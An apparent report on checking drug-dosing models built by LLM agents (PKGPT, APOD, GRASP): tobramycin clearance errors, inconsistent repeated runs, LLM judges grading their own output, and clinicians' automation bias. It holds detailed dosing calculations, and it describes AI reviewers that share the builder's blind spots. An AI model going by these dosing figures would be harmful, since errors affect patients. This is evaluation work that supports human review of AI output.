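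| Model | Clearance at 20 mL/min | Clearance at 120 mL/min | Daily dose at 20 mL/min | Daily dose at 120 mL/min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKGPT | 2.9 L/h | 2.9 L/h | 173 mg | 173 mg |
| Human expert | 2.3 L/h | 3.5 L/h | 138 mg | 210 mg |
| Lixoft | 1.4 L/h | 6.7 L/h | 86 mg | 400 mg |
| Aarons and colleagues | 1.2 L/h | 7.1 L/h | 71 mg | 425 mg |

The last two rows are more consistent with physiology. *Tobramycin exposure from active calcium sulfate bone graft substitute* treats tobramycin clearance as equal to creatinine clearance, because the kidneys remove the whole dose by filtration. A creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min is 1.2 L/h. For the expert's 2.3 L/h to be right, nearly half the drug would have to leave the body by some other route.

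If Aarons and colleagues are right, the expert's model corrects only a small part of PKGPT's dosing error. The expert's dose would give the patient with poor kidneys an average of 4.9 mg/L, almost twice the target, and the patient with good kidneys only 1.2 mg/L. PKGPT's dose would give them 6.1 and 1.0 mg/L. Even with the expert's dose split into three a day, and assuming a volume of 20 L, the first patient would have about 3.8 mg/L in the blood just before each dose, above the 2 mg/L limit that Lixoft sets to avoid toxicity.

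It isn't clear why the expert's power is so low. Errors in measuring creatinine clearance can make its effect look weaker, but the other two analyses seem to have used the same measurements. The variation between patients may help explain this. Lixoft estimated the standard deviation of clearance at 0.56 on the logarithmic scale before adding covariates, and at 0.31 after including creatinine clearance. PKGPT's model has no covariates, yet its standard deviation is only 0.24, and the expert's is 0.17. Both models therefore describe patients whose clearances differ much less than in Lixoft's analysis.

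One possible cause is a mistake in the data file. The agent and the expert both used a file that Kwack and colleagues had converted to NONMEM's format, so comparing the two models couldn't reveal an error in it. This is only a guess, but it would also help explain why PKGPT rejected creatinine clearance. In Lixoft's analysis, that effect had a p-value below one in a quadrillion. Ayral and colleagues also found it with two automated searches using one compartment, and Chauvin, Ayral and Traynard (2018) found it using two compartments in *COSSAC for efficient covariate selection*. A reviewer could compare the converted file with the original line by line, then fix the power at 1 and see how much worse the fit becomes. If the data seem to contradict such a well-established effect, the reviewer should suspect the data or the rest of the model before doubting the effect.

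### A blinded comparison in children

Automated selection did much better in *Double-Blinded External Evaluation of Predictive Performance*, which compared pyDarwin with human modellers. One group built a tobramycin model by hand, using 442 concentrations from 63 children with cystic fibrosis. A second group, working blind, ran pyDarwin on the same data. Both groups followed an analysis plan written in advance so that they would explore comparable options.

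pyDarwin's search covered twenty features, including the number of compartments and possible effects of weight, fat-free mass, kidney function, sex and other medicines. It also covered a maturation function, a curve describing how kidney function develops after birth. The score included a penalty of 3 points for each percentage point by which simulated total exposure differed from the observed exposure, so the search favoured models that predicted the quantity clinicians use to set the dose.

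The two groups chose nearly the same patient factors. Both models included maturation and estimated kidney function for clearance, and weight for volume. The human group estimated the powers for weight, while pyDarwin's model used fixed values. The human model had one compartment and pyDarwin's had two. According to the abstract, pyDarwin's model had the lower Akaike information criterion, a score similar to the BIC but usually with a smaller penalty per parameter. However, the order of the two values in the abstract, 1465.7 and 1392.8, would give the human model the lower score, presumably by mistake.

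The pyDarwin model had less bias and more precision when predicting 1,177 concentrations in 147 other children. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of OFVs, because neither group had fitted its model to these children.

The comparison suggests that once experts have chosen the candidate model features, a broad software search can match or beat experienced modellers at combining them. It doesn't show that software can work out which patient factors matter for a new drug, because people put the maturation curve and the kidney effect on the list of options, and the curve's coefficients came from earlier research. The comparison also covers only one drug and one group of modellers, and modellers with more time or a different plan might have kept the second compartment.

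The human group's model appears to be the one in *Personalized tobramycin dosing in children with cystic fibrosis*, since the hospitals, the number of children and two modellers' initials match. The team added size, maturation and kidney function to the model before testing anything else. Two earlier studies, of 257 and 35 children, had kept only weight in their models. Kidney function increases with size as children grow, so weight can stand in for kidney function in most of them, but not in a child whose kidneys are failing.

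### Questions for the reviewer

The reviewer should first ask whether a patient factor's effect has a credible mechanism, and then whether that mechanism supports an effect as large as the one in the model. In the expert's tobramycin model, the mechanism for kidney function is credible but does not support an effect of the size given. An effect with no known mechanism may still be real, but it needs support from other data. *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data* describes one way to get that support. The team repeated the stepwise search on different subsets of the patients to check that the same effects kept appearing, and set aside 20% of patients for a separate evaluation. These checks can expose a chance finding, but not a mistake that affects the whole dataset.

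The patients missing from the data matter as much as those in it. The paediatric tobramycin team found that CFTR modulators, a group of cystic fibrosis drugs, had no effect on tobramycin. But only three of the 94 hospital admissions in the study involved the newest triple combination, and six involved ivacaftor alone, so the team cautions that highly effective modulators need further study. Software can count the patients in each group, but someone who knows who will receive the drug has to notice which groups are absent.

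Age raises a similar concern. Only ten of those admissions were of children under two, but their recommended dose changed the most, from the standard 10 mg/kg to a median of 15.1 mg/kg. In the team's simulations, the new dose raised the share of under-twos who reached the target exposure from 15% to 62%. The same model calculated the doses and simulated the results, so the improvement depends on the model being right for very young children. Much of its information about them comes from the maturation curve from earlier research.

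A covariate also has to make enough difference to change a dose. Statistical significance doesn't show this, since a large study can detect a 3% difference in clearance that no prescriber would act on. *Tigecycline Dosing Strategies in Critically Ill Liver-Impaired Patients* also required a covariate to reduce the unexplained variation in clearance by more than 10% before the team considered it for dose adjustment. That rule is easy to automate but can miss a factor, such as kidney failure, that is rare in the study and important for the few patients who have it. Calculating the dose for a patient at each end of the covariate's range, as in the tobramycin table, avoids this problem.

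Finally, the reviewer should check how the model behaves outside the range of the data. In the paediatric study, estimated kidney function ran from 58 to 265 mL/min, and all the simulated children had normal creatinine levels for their age. The dosing formula divides kidney function by a reference value of 127.3 and raises the result to a fixed power of 0.4. A child with a value of 30, far below any in the study, would therefore get 56% of the dose for a child of the same age and size at the reference value. If tobramycin clearance falls in proportion to filtration, the child with the lower value can clear only 24% as much drug, so the recommended dose would produce about 2.4 times the intended exposure. Software can warn when someone enters a value below 58, but a clinician has to decide whether to use another model or start with a smaller dose and measure blood levels early.

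## Repeating the run and using AI as a reviewer

The checks so far apply to one finished model, but an agent that gets the same data again may build a different one. Fitting software normally gives the same answer whenever it starts from the same code, values and settings. An LLM chooses its words partly at random, so its second attempt at the code can differ from its first. Kwack and colleagues got these results from PKGPT's three runs on each dataset:

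| Dataset | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin, OFV | 484 | 1,209 | 1,621 |
| Theophylline, OFV | 166 | 180 | 898 |
| Tobramycin, OFV | 162 | 208 | 178 |
| Tobramycin, compartments | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the second and third warfarin runs, the covariance step failed and shrinkage reached 99.3% and 100%, so those models described almost nothing about how patients differ in at least one parameter. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. But if only one run in three were usable, a company that ran the agent once would have a 67% chance of getting an unusable model. The chance of getting at least one usable model would be 70% with three runs and 87% with five.

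Extra runs only help if someone can tell which one to keep. That is easy for warfarin, because the statistical checks reject both bad runs. It is harder for tobramycin. The third run ended with an OFV only 4 points above the human expert's, so a user who saw just that run would have had little reason to suspect that another would find a second compartment. (In the second run, the agent had switched to a cruder approximation of the likelihood, so its OFV isn't strictly comparable with the other two.)

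### Randomness in the LLM and sensitivity to starting values

Kwack and colleagues name two possible sources of this variation. One is the LLM's random choice of words, which can lead to a different structure, error model or set of random effects. The other is NONMEM's sensitivity to its starting values. These sources overlap in PKGPT because the LLM also writes the starting values.

The second and third warfarin runs look more like failed fits than different judgements about the drug. All three runs used one compartment, yet the second and third OFVs were 725 and 1,136 points above the first. The expert's absorption delay and weight effects together had lowered the OFV of PKGPT's best model by only 190 points. Starting values also caused the implausible theophylline run.

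Setting an LLM's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero may not make its answers repeatable. At zero the LLM should always pick the most probable next word, but Kwack and colleagues point out that a rented LLM's output can still vary because small rounding differences arise when the vendor's hardware runs many calculations in parallel. Even perfect repeatability would only give the user the same drug model each time, whether or not it was right. Some randomness is also useful in a search. Ferrara and colleagues set the temperature at 0.3 for APOD's first proposals, then raised it to 0.7 so that the LLM would explore more.

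Separating the two sources properly would take an experiment that fixes the temperature, the random seed and the starting values, which the PKGPT team did not attempt. A modeller can get part of the answer without an LLM by refitting the final code from one run with twenty sets of starting values. If the OFVs vary widely, starting values alone can explain much of the variation. The modeller can then refit the code from all the runs with comparable starting values, and any remaining differences come from what the LLM wrote. Refitting doesn't show how an early mistake affected later decisions, which matters for PKGPT because it can't return to an earlier phase.

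### What agreement between runs is worth

Kwack and colleagues suggest combining runs by taking a majority vote on the structure, taking starting values from the median of several runs, or accepting a structure only if a minimum number of runs reach it.

A majority vote on their own tobramycin runs would have chosen one compartment, two to one. It would have rejected the structure the expert chose in Lixoft's tutorial, which improved the BIC by 27 points. As discussed earlier, one compartment may be enough for ordinary dosing, but for reasons unrelated to the vote.

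The arithmetic of voting explains the problem. If each run has a chance p of finding the right structure, and the wrong runs all agree with each other, the majority of three is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

If an agent picks the right structure with probability p, a majority vote over three independent runs is right with probability 0.90 when p = 0.8 and 0.10 when p = 0.2. Voting therefore improves accuracy when p is above 0.5 and reduces it when p is below 0.5, and the user can't know p in advance because it depends on the dataset. Unanimity isn't strong evidence either. An agent that picks a given structure only 37% of the time will still pick it in all three runs about one time in twenty. For ten unanimous runs to be equally likely, the agent would have to pick that structure 74% of the time.

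More runs would show more precisely what the agent tends to conclude, but not whether those conclusions are correct. *Large-Language-Model–Guided Discovery of Population Pharmacokinetic Structural Models*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ferrara, Soucail and colleagues, reports that an early version of APOD identified the structure of seven out of ten simulated drugs, consistently across five runs. It was apparently just as consistent about the three it got wrong. One of these was a simulated version of the cancer drug paclitaxel with saturable elimination, meaning that clearance falls as the concentration rises because the body's capacity to remove the drug fills up. Even a later version with a stronger LLM concluded that "nonlinear elimination is not supported by the data", although the data came from a model with that feature. The team attributed this to the agent confusing a mechanism that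 couldn't be determined from the data with one that didn't exist.

Conventional software can be consistently wrong too. In the full APOD study, mlxModelFinder searched one of the tumour-growth datasets five times with different random seeds and missed the true equation every time.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement, since at least one of the conflicting models must be wrong. A reviewer should compare the models' structures and also the quantity that matters for the decision, such as the recommended dose. If a one-compartment and a two-compartment model lead to nearly the same dose for every kind of patient, the disagreement may be harmless. Two models with the same structure would be counted as agreeing in a vote on structure, even if one led to twice the dose.

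### The case for letting an LLM judge plausibility

PKGPT's quality score doesn't include plausibility, so the tobramycin result can't show that an LLM is unable to judge it. There is a serious argument that an LLM can judge plausibility. It has been trained on far more pharmacology than any one reviewer has read, and it can examine every candidate model instead of only the final one. Human reviewers also miss errors.

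APOD is the best evidence for this view. Besides standard errors and shrinkage, its LLM receives residuals grouped by time and by concentration, and several numbers from the visual predictive check. It uses fit, identifiability and plausibility to choose what to try next. In 150 runs on simulated data, the model kept after the first round had the right structure 67% of the time. Later rounds corrected 44 of the 49 wrong choices, and 96% of the final models had the right structure.

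Ferrara and colleagues' stripped-down version, which used only the BIC, reached 88%. It was also less likely to find the right set of parameters that vary between patients, doing so in 59% of runs compared with 70% for the full agent. It fitted 37 models in a typical run instead of 10, and took 11 minutes instead of 4.

The full agent reached 96% with Claude Opus 4.5, 89% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 72% with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 67% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's code almost always ran, so syntax errors don't explain its lower figure. On two of the three datasets where it failed every time, it typically stopped after three or four models, whereas Opus 4.5 tried twelve or thirteen. The approach can work, but a company that switches LLMs needs to test the agent again.

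The full agent's advantage may not come from judging plausibility, because the stripped-down version also lost most of its diagnostics. The stripped-down version's mistakes suggest that the residuals mattered. It made nine structural errors in 75 runs, five of them on the two datasets with a delay before absorption. Leaving the delay out of a model creates a pattern in the earliest residuals, as it probably would for warfarin, and an agent that can see the residuals could correct the model without knowing any biology. A cleaner experiment would keep every diagnostic and remove only the instruction to consider plausibility.

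The extra information didn't help in every case. For a simulated two-compartment tablet, the full agent found the right set of varying parameters in 10% of runs, while the stripped-down version found it in 80%.

### What the APOD tests left out

The parameter values for the simulated drugs came from published analyses of ordinary drugs such as theophylline, imatinib and docetaxel. Each dataset had 60 patients, with eight to eleven samples per patient. The team checked that the data could determine the true model's parameters and revised any design that failed. This is a sensible way to test whether an agent can find a structure, but it excludes the situation that misled PKGPT with tobramycin, where the data could hardly determine the peripheral volume.

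APOD's task leaves out the drug's name, so APOD can only apply general limits. PKGPT's peripheral volume of 149 L isn't unusual by those limits, since one of the benchmark's simulated drugs has a true peripheral volume of 452 L. As tested, APOD might have rejected PKGPT's tobramycin model because the estimate was imprecise, but it couldn't have detected that the value was impossible for tobramycin.

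People made some of the decisions for the agent. It received the residual-error model as an input, and for the simulated data this was the model that generated the noise. A company analyzing real patient data would have to choose that model itself. Because APOD leaves out covariates, the tests can't show whether the agent would miss the effects of weight or kidney function.

The same group's work on tumours in mice provides more direct evidence on plausibility. In *Automating Tumor Dynamics model discovery with Large Language Models*, Soucail, Ferrara and colleagues instructed an agent to propose biologically plausible models, but it returned a maximum tumour volume of 1,900 mm³, where about 10,000 is typical, and a starting tumour five times larger than the cells the researchers had injected. They note that expert modellers would have preferred a different growth equation.

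APOD later modelled what appear to be the same experiments. For the breast tumours, it estimated a maximum of 1,710 mm³ with a relative standard error of only 5%. For the lung tumours, it fixed the maximum at 1,800 mm³ instead of estimating it. The equations differ, so the numbers aren't fully comparable. But if 10,000 mm³ is a fair benchmark, APOD's plausibility step accepted nearly the same odd value, and the small standard error would not have alerted a reviewer.

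### Forecasts for 19 later patients

Ferrara and colleagues also tried APOD on a problem with no established model. Radioligand therapy delivers radiation to tumours through the blood and can lower the number of platelets, the cell fragments that stop bleeding. The agent used the records of 44 patients to build a model in which young cells in the bone marrow multiply, mature in stages and enter the blood as platelets. The model resembles a well-known one of chemotherapy's effects.

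The team then tested the model on 19 patients treated later at the same hospital. The model predicted how low each patient's platelet count would fall in later treatment cycles, using a median of three counts per patient from the first cycle. The 90% prediction intervals contained the true lowest count for all 19. The model flagged 11 of the 12 patients whose counts later crossed the threshold for mild platelet loss, and wrongly flagged two of the other seven.

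This is a good result, and stronger evidence than any comparison of fits, because the agent had never seen these patients. But it tests prediction, and two parts of the equations are still open to question. The model uses a single constant, with a half-life of 1.7 days, for both the rate at which cells mature and the rate at which the drug's effect fades, though there is no biological reason for the two to be equal. The model also includes feedback that speeds up cell production when platelets are low, but at the estimated strength, losing half the platelets raises production by only 2%. A haematologist might find that too weak, or might attribute it to the lasting damage that radiation does to bone marrow.

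These details may not matter for predicting who will need closer monitoring on the standard schedule, but they matter more when a doctor wants to change it. For one patient, the model predicts that halving the dose from the second cycle on would cut the chance of mild platelet loss from 94% to 59%. Nobody has compared that kind of prediction with observations. None of the 19 patients had more than mild platelet loss, so the predictions are also untested for the severe cases that doctors most want to avoid.

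### Automatic constraint checks and an LLM as judge

Some plausibility rules are simple enough for ordinary code to check. *GRASP* (Bazgir, Manthapuri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around such rules at the drug company Genentech. The system edits quantitative systems pharmacology models, which describe a drug's targets and the surrounding biology and are usually much larger than population models. A user types a request, such as adding a receptor that binds the drug, and several agents running on GPT-4o change the model's code.

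GRASP stores the model as a graph in which reactions and other relationships link the compartments, molecules and parameters. When the user adds something, the system follows the links up to three steps to find other values that need to change. It checks that units agree, that clearances lie within physiological ranges, and that mass is conserved, so that drug leaving one place either arrives somewhere else or leaves the body.

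In 150 test cases, these steps reduced the share of constraint errors from 27% to 6%. This is the study's firmest result because conventional code counted the errors. The system also produced models with 89% of parameters in a physiological range, compared with 34% for an LLM that wrote code directly from the request. Part of that improvement came from users, because GRASP asks them about missing values and requires confirmation before it changes the model. PKGPT's tobramycin model would have passed the checks on units and mass balance. A range check would have caught its peripheral volume only if the limits were specific to the drug or its family.

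The evidence on overall plausibility is weaker. GPT-4o gave GRASP's models 9 out of 10 for biological plausibility and gave 7 to those from two simpler methods that used prompts written with expert guidance. But GPT-4o had also built all of these models, so anything it misunderstood about pharmacology could have affected both the models and the scores.

The marking criteria contain a likely example. They give a clearance of 4 mL per day and a central volume of 3 to 5 L as realistic for biologics, which are large protein drugs such as antibodies. With a volume of 4 L, the half-life would be

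0.693 × 4 / 0.004 = 693 days

Antibody drugs typically have a half-life of a few weeks. The criteria probably mean a clearance of 4 mL per day for each kilogram of body weight. At 70 kg, that gives a half-life of about 10 days from the central volume alone, and longer once the drug's spread into tissue is included. A judge that followed the criteria literally would give high marks to a clearance 70 times too low.

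In a separate, better-designed test, Bazgir and colleagues used three LLMs as judges, hid which system had produced each answer, and mixed in items with known answers to catch unreliable judges. The judges agreed fairly well, but as with repeated runs, they could agree because they share a mistake. The team acknowledges that such scores are inherently subjective.

### When builder and reviewer make the same mistakes

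Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 10 of every 100 models, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of serious mistakes in general. If the reviewer is just as good at catching this agent's mistakes, two bad models get through. But if it runs on an LLM similar to the agent's and catches only 30% of them, seven get through. A company that tested the reviewer on errors invented by people would measure the 80% and miss the problem. The company should test it on errors that agents have made, such as the one in the tobramycin volume.

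APOD's results give an indirect idea of how much LLMs from different companies have in common. Three of its fifteen simulated datasets had saturable elimination. Averaging the published recovery rates separately for those three and the other twelve gives:

| Tool | Saturable elimination | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| APOD with Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 100% |
| APOD with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 95% |
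| APOD with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27% | 83% |
| APOD with GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 82% |
| mlxModelFinder | 100% | 90% |

All four LLMs did worse on saturable elimination, which accounts for every structural error that Opus 4.5 made. mlxModelFinder found it every time, so the data were good enough to reveal it. All four LLMs used the same prompts and loop, which may be partly responsible. Either way, replacing one LLM reviewer with another would leave this weakness largely in place.

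The mistake would matter to patients. In one of these simulated drugs, the body can remove at most 25 mg per hour, and it works at half that rate when the concentration is 5 mg/L. With a constant infusion at rate R, the concentration settles at

R × 5 / (25 − R)

An infusion of 10 mg per hour leads to a concentration of 3.3 mg/L, and 20 mg per hour leads to 20 mg/L. Doubling the infusion rate therefore raises the concentration sixfold. If clearance were constant, the concentration would only double.

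A second tool that works differently is therefore a better check than a second LLM. mlxModelFinder has a weakness too, as it missed the tumour-growth equation five times, but APOD found that equation in all ten runs with Opus 4.5. If a company runs both tools and their results differ, a person can examine that specific difference.

An AI reviewer is still useful for looking for problems, because false warnings do little harm. Its approval is much less useful, particularly when the same LLM built the model. In PKGPT, APOD and GRASP, each system's internal critic is the LLM that built the model, with different instructions.

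### Recall from training data

Pharmacology has a few famous datasets. The theophylline data appear in NONMEM's user guide, and the warfarin data go back to a study from the 1960s. An LLM may have been trained on many published models of both. If it proposes one of those models, the user can't easily tell whether it derived the structure from the data or reproduced it from its training data.

In the clearest example, the early version of APOD wasn't given the drug's name and chose one compartment for irinotecan, a cancer drug whose published model has three. When the team supplied the name, the agent produced the published model. The patients' data hadn't changed, so the new information came from what the LLM had read. The name could still have led the agent to test a structure that the data support, as an expert would.

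Recall doesn't explain all of the agent's results. In the same abstract, Ferrara and colleagues report that its models of theophylline and warfarin differed from the published ones and fitted better. For warfarin, the agent replaced simple absorption with a series of stages that delays the drug's arrival in the blood, and the BIC improved by 200 points. If these are the same data that PKGPT used, most of the 190-point gap between PKGPT and the expert probably came from the absorption delay rather than weight. PKGPT found neither feature, which also shows that an LLM can work on a famous dataset without reproducing what experts know about it.

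Kwack and colleagues warn that LLMs may favour structures that appear often in their training data, and that changing the temperature won't fix this. Ten runs could therefore all reach the standard textbook model even if it is wrong, and an AI reviewer trained on the same papers would rate it as plausible. The error would be hardest to notice for a drug that departs from the usual pattern, or for patients the textbooks don't cover.

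Simulated data don't necessarily avoid the problem. In *TOWARD AUTONOMOUS PHARMACOMETRICS*, Berrah and Woillard tested a pair of LLM agents on simulated patients taking tacrolimus, a drug that prevents organ rejection. The agents recovered the true structure after six rounds, but it came from a model that Woillard and others published in 2011, which the LLM could have read. The agents also correctly rejected sex, a covariate the researchers had added at random. This is only weak evidence that the agents resist false findings, because a single test at the usual 5% threshold would reject a random covariate 95% of the time.

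Hiding the drug's name from the agent limits what it can recall about the drug, but also removes the knowledge it needs to check whether a model is plausible for that drug. A company can run the agent both with and without the name. If the model's structure changes when the agent is given the name, a modeller should fit both versions and check whether the data support the new one or are merely consistent with it.

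A stricter test would use simulated data that contradict the textbook. A team could simulate concentrations of a drug like tobramycin, label the data with the drug's name, and include a group of patients who eliminate half of each dose by a route other than the kidneys. An agent that relied on memory would probably report the usual kidney effect for everyone, while one that followed the data would find the unusual group. The team could also give the correct, unusual model to an AI reviewer and see whether it asks for more evidence or rejects the model because it doesn't match the literature.

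## Sending models to experts, and testing whether they catch errors

An AI reviewer can share the builder's mistakes, so a person has to examine at least some of the models, and a team needs a rule for choosing which. Kwack and colleagues propose that PKGPT should send a model to an expert whenever any of these things happens:

- the covariance step fails
- an estimate falls outside its physiologically plausible range
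- independent runs on the same data produce different structures
- the model lacks a covariate from a mandatory checklist

Kwack and colleagues based these triggers on the failures in their study. The table applies the triggers to the study's nine runs. It includes only the faults they describe, so some runs may have more.

| Run | Triggers |
|---|---|
| Warfarin 1 | Missing covariate (weight) |
| Warfarin 2 and 3 | Failed covariance step |
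| Theophylline 1 and 2 | Failed covariance step |
| Theophylline 3 | Failed covariance step; implausible clearance |
| Tobramycin 1 | Failed covariance step; implausible peripheral volume; different structures; missing covariates (kidney function and weight) |
| Tobramycin 2 and 3 | Different structures |

All nine runs need review under these rules, so the triggers would not have saved the expert any work. This may be the right result, since most of the nine had serious faults, but it is still unclear how often the triggers would flag a sound model.

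The checklist is the only check that flags the best warfarin run, and it does so only if it includes body weight. A longer checklist isn't always better. Variants of the gene CYP2C9 also change how fast people clear warfarin, but the dataset records only weight, age and sex, so a checklist that included the gene would flag every model of these data, even a good one.

The human expert's three models would probably set off none of the four triggers. Their covariance steps succeeded, Kwack and colleagues considered their estimates plausible, and the warfarin and tobramycin models include the covariates that PKGPT missed. But the tobramycin model's kidney effect is probably far too weak, and the triggers would not detect that error.

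The chance of a flag for different structures also depends on how many times the team runs the agent. Suppose each run has an 80% chance of choosing one structure and a 20% chance of choosing another. The chance of getting both structures is 48% with three runs, 89% with ten and zero with one. A team could get fewer flags by running the agent less, so it should fix the number of runs in advance.

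Triggers may also make people less careful with unflagged models. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians and an AI system that withholds some predictions. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool, the rate of missed cases was 13 percentage points higher with this system than with no AI. Among the 78 who had used one, it was 2 points higher. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, and a reviewer could do the same with an unflagged model.

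### Do experts notice when the software is wrong?

It is unclear whether anyone has measured how many known errors pharmacometricians or regulatory assessors catch in AI-built models. Kwack and colleagues call human oversight a core requirement, but they didn't test it. *Leveraging large language models in pharmacometrics* (2025) used LLMs to turn 44 NONMEM output files into diagrams, tables and reports. It also describes expert review as essential, but its abstract doesn't mention testing the experts.

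The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

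| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The test was harsh because the researchers first gave the radiologists a reason to trust the suggestions, then made 30% of the suggestions wrong.

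Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians diagnosed 76.1% of cases correctly, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered recommendations.

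That average includes three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice were right in only about 62% of the three cases where the advice was wrong. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect of reading a wrong recommendation may be larger. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

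A study of pathologists comes closer to drug modelling because the experts had to judge a number. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the same people judged the same images with an AI estimate on the screen. The team counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or 7%, someone who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer that agreed with it. In another 29, someone corrected a wrong answer after seeing correct AI advice.

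The 7% is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes the images where the AI was right, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. But people sometimes change their minds when they estimate the same difficult image twice, even without AI, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure how often.

The study's finding on anchoring, the pull of a number that a person has just seen, is more useful here. People's final estimates were roughly a weighted average of their own earlier figure (weight 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). Suppose a reviewer expects tobramycin clearance to be proportional to kidney function, which means a power of 1, and then sees a power of 0.236 in the AI's output. With the same weights, the reviewer would settle on about 0.65. A sixfold difference in kidney function would then change clearance about threefold instead of sixfold, which the reviewer might well consider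 a reasonable compromise.

Other results are more encouraging. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady when an LLM gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. On those overall figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy if it were right more than about a quarter of the time. But average accuracy is the wrong measure for a reviewer whose job is to catch bad models, because a reviewer who approves everything will score well if most models are good.

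### How far these results carry over

Reviewing a drug model resembles these tasks in that an expert judges a finished answer that looks plausible, which often comes with a written justification. But the reviewer has hours or days and can refit the model, while the pathologists sometimes had ten seconds.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives a reason to expect less automation bias among pharmacometricians. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers, or experts doing tasks unlike their usual work. When experts did work that matched their jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that participants in many experiments had little incentive to check the advice properly, which shouldn't apply to someone whose name is on a dosing model.

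*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify, so we might expect reviewers to defer more to drug models that are difficult to check. It also reports that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An agent can easily produce such explanations. APOD's claim that the data did not support nonlinear elimination sounds like a careful finding, and a reviewer would have to fit another model to discover that it was false.

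The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. Even in this simple task, they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. If reviewers have to find the data file, install the right software and rewrite the code before testing a suspicious volume, some will let it pass. A team can address this with fairly little work by giving reviewers a tool that fixes a parameter at a chosen value and refits the rest with one command.

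A company should therefore not use any of the percentages from medicine to estimate how well its own reviewers will perform. But those results make it unsafe to assume that an expert who knows the right answer will still give it after seeing a wrong one.

### Four ways to review a model

Pharmacometricians have several ways to make review depend less on the agent's output. The times for writing down an expectation and using a checklist are rough guesses because nobody seems to have measured them for drug models.

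| Method | Extra time per model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write down an expectation before seeing the output | Perhaps half an hour | The expectation can be wrong |
| Build some of the models independently | Days to weeks for each one built | Leaves most models unchecked |
| Work through a checklist | Perhaps an hour | Misses whatever isn't on the list |
| Ask a second reviewer | As long as the first review | Both reviewers may miss the same error |

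**Forming an expectation.** Before opening the results, the reviewer writes down the clearance, total volume and half-life they expect, and which patient factors should matter and by how much. For tobramycin in these patients, these might be a clearance of about 3.5 L/h, a total volume of about 15 L, and a power near 1 for the effect of kidney function. A reviewer with this list would have noticed both PKGPT's peripheral volume of 149 L and the expert's power of 0.236. But a reviewer who expected a half-life of three hours would have wrongly faulted PKGPT's slow phase, so a mismatch should lead to a closer look instead of automatic rejection.

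The best evidence for this method comes from *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, which reports an experiment with trainee teachers. Trainees who made their own plan before seeing the AI's were less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation. The benefit occurred mostly in the trials where the AI was wrong.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seeing the AI's analysis first raised scores on the final diagnosis and next steps by 8.9 points. But the AI scored 87% by itself, so the trial is better evidence of how doctors use good advice than of how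 they resist bad advice. Cases took about ten minutes each, and answering first took 57 seconds longer per case, though that difference could also be due to chance.

The trial also found anchoring in the opposite direction, with clinicians' answers influencing the AI's. When clinicians entered their answers before the AI gave its analysis, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A reviewer should therefore keep the written expectation from the agent until it has finished. Otherwise, the agent may return the reviewer's opinion as if it were a finding from the data.

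**Independent modelling.** Kwack and colleagues' study demonstrates this method well, since comparison with the expert's models revealed many of PKGPT's errors. But an independent modeller should start from the original data, not from a converted file like the one the expert and the agent shared.

Rebuilding a model takes enough resources that a team can rebuild only a sample. If five of 50 models have a serious fault and the team rebuilds five at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty model is only 42%. Random rebuilding can help estimate how often the agent fails, but a team that wants to protect patients should instead choose the models that most influence doses. A conventional search program can rebuild more models, in about an hour of computing each, but it can use only the features in its library.

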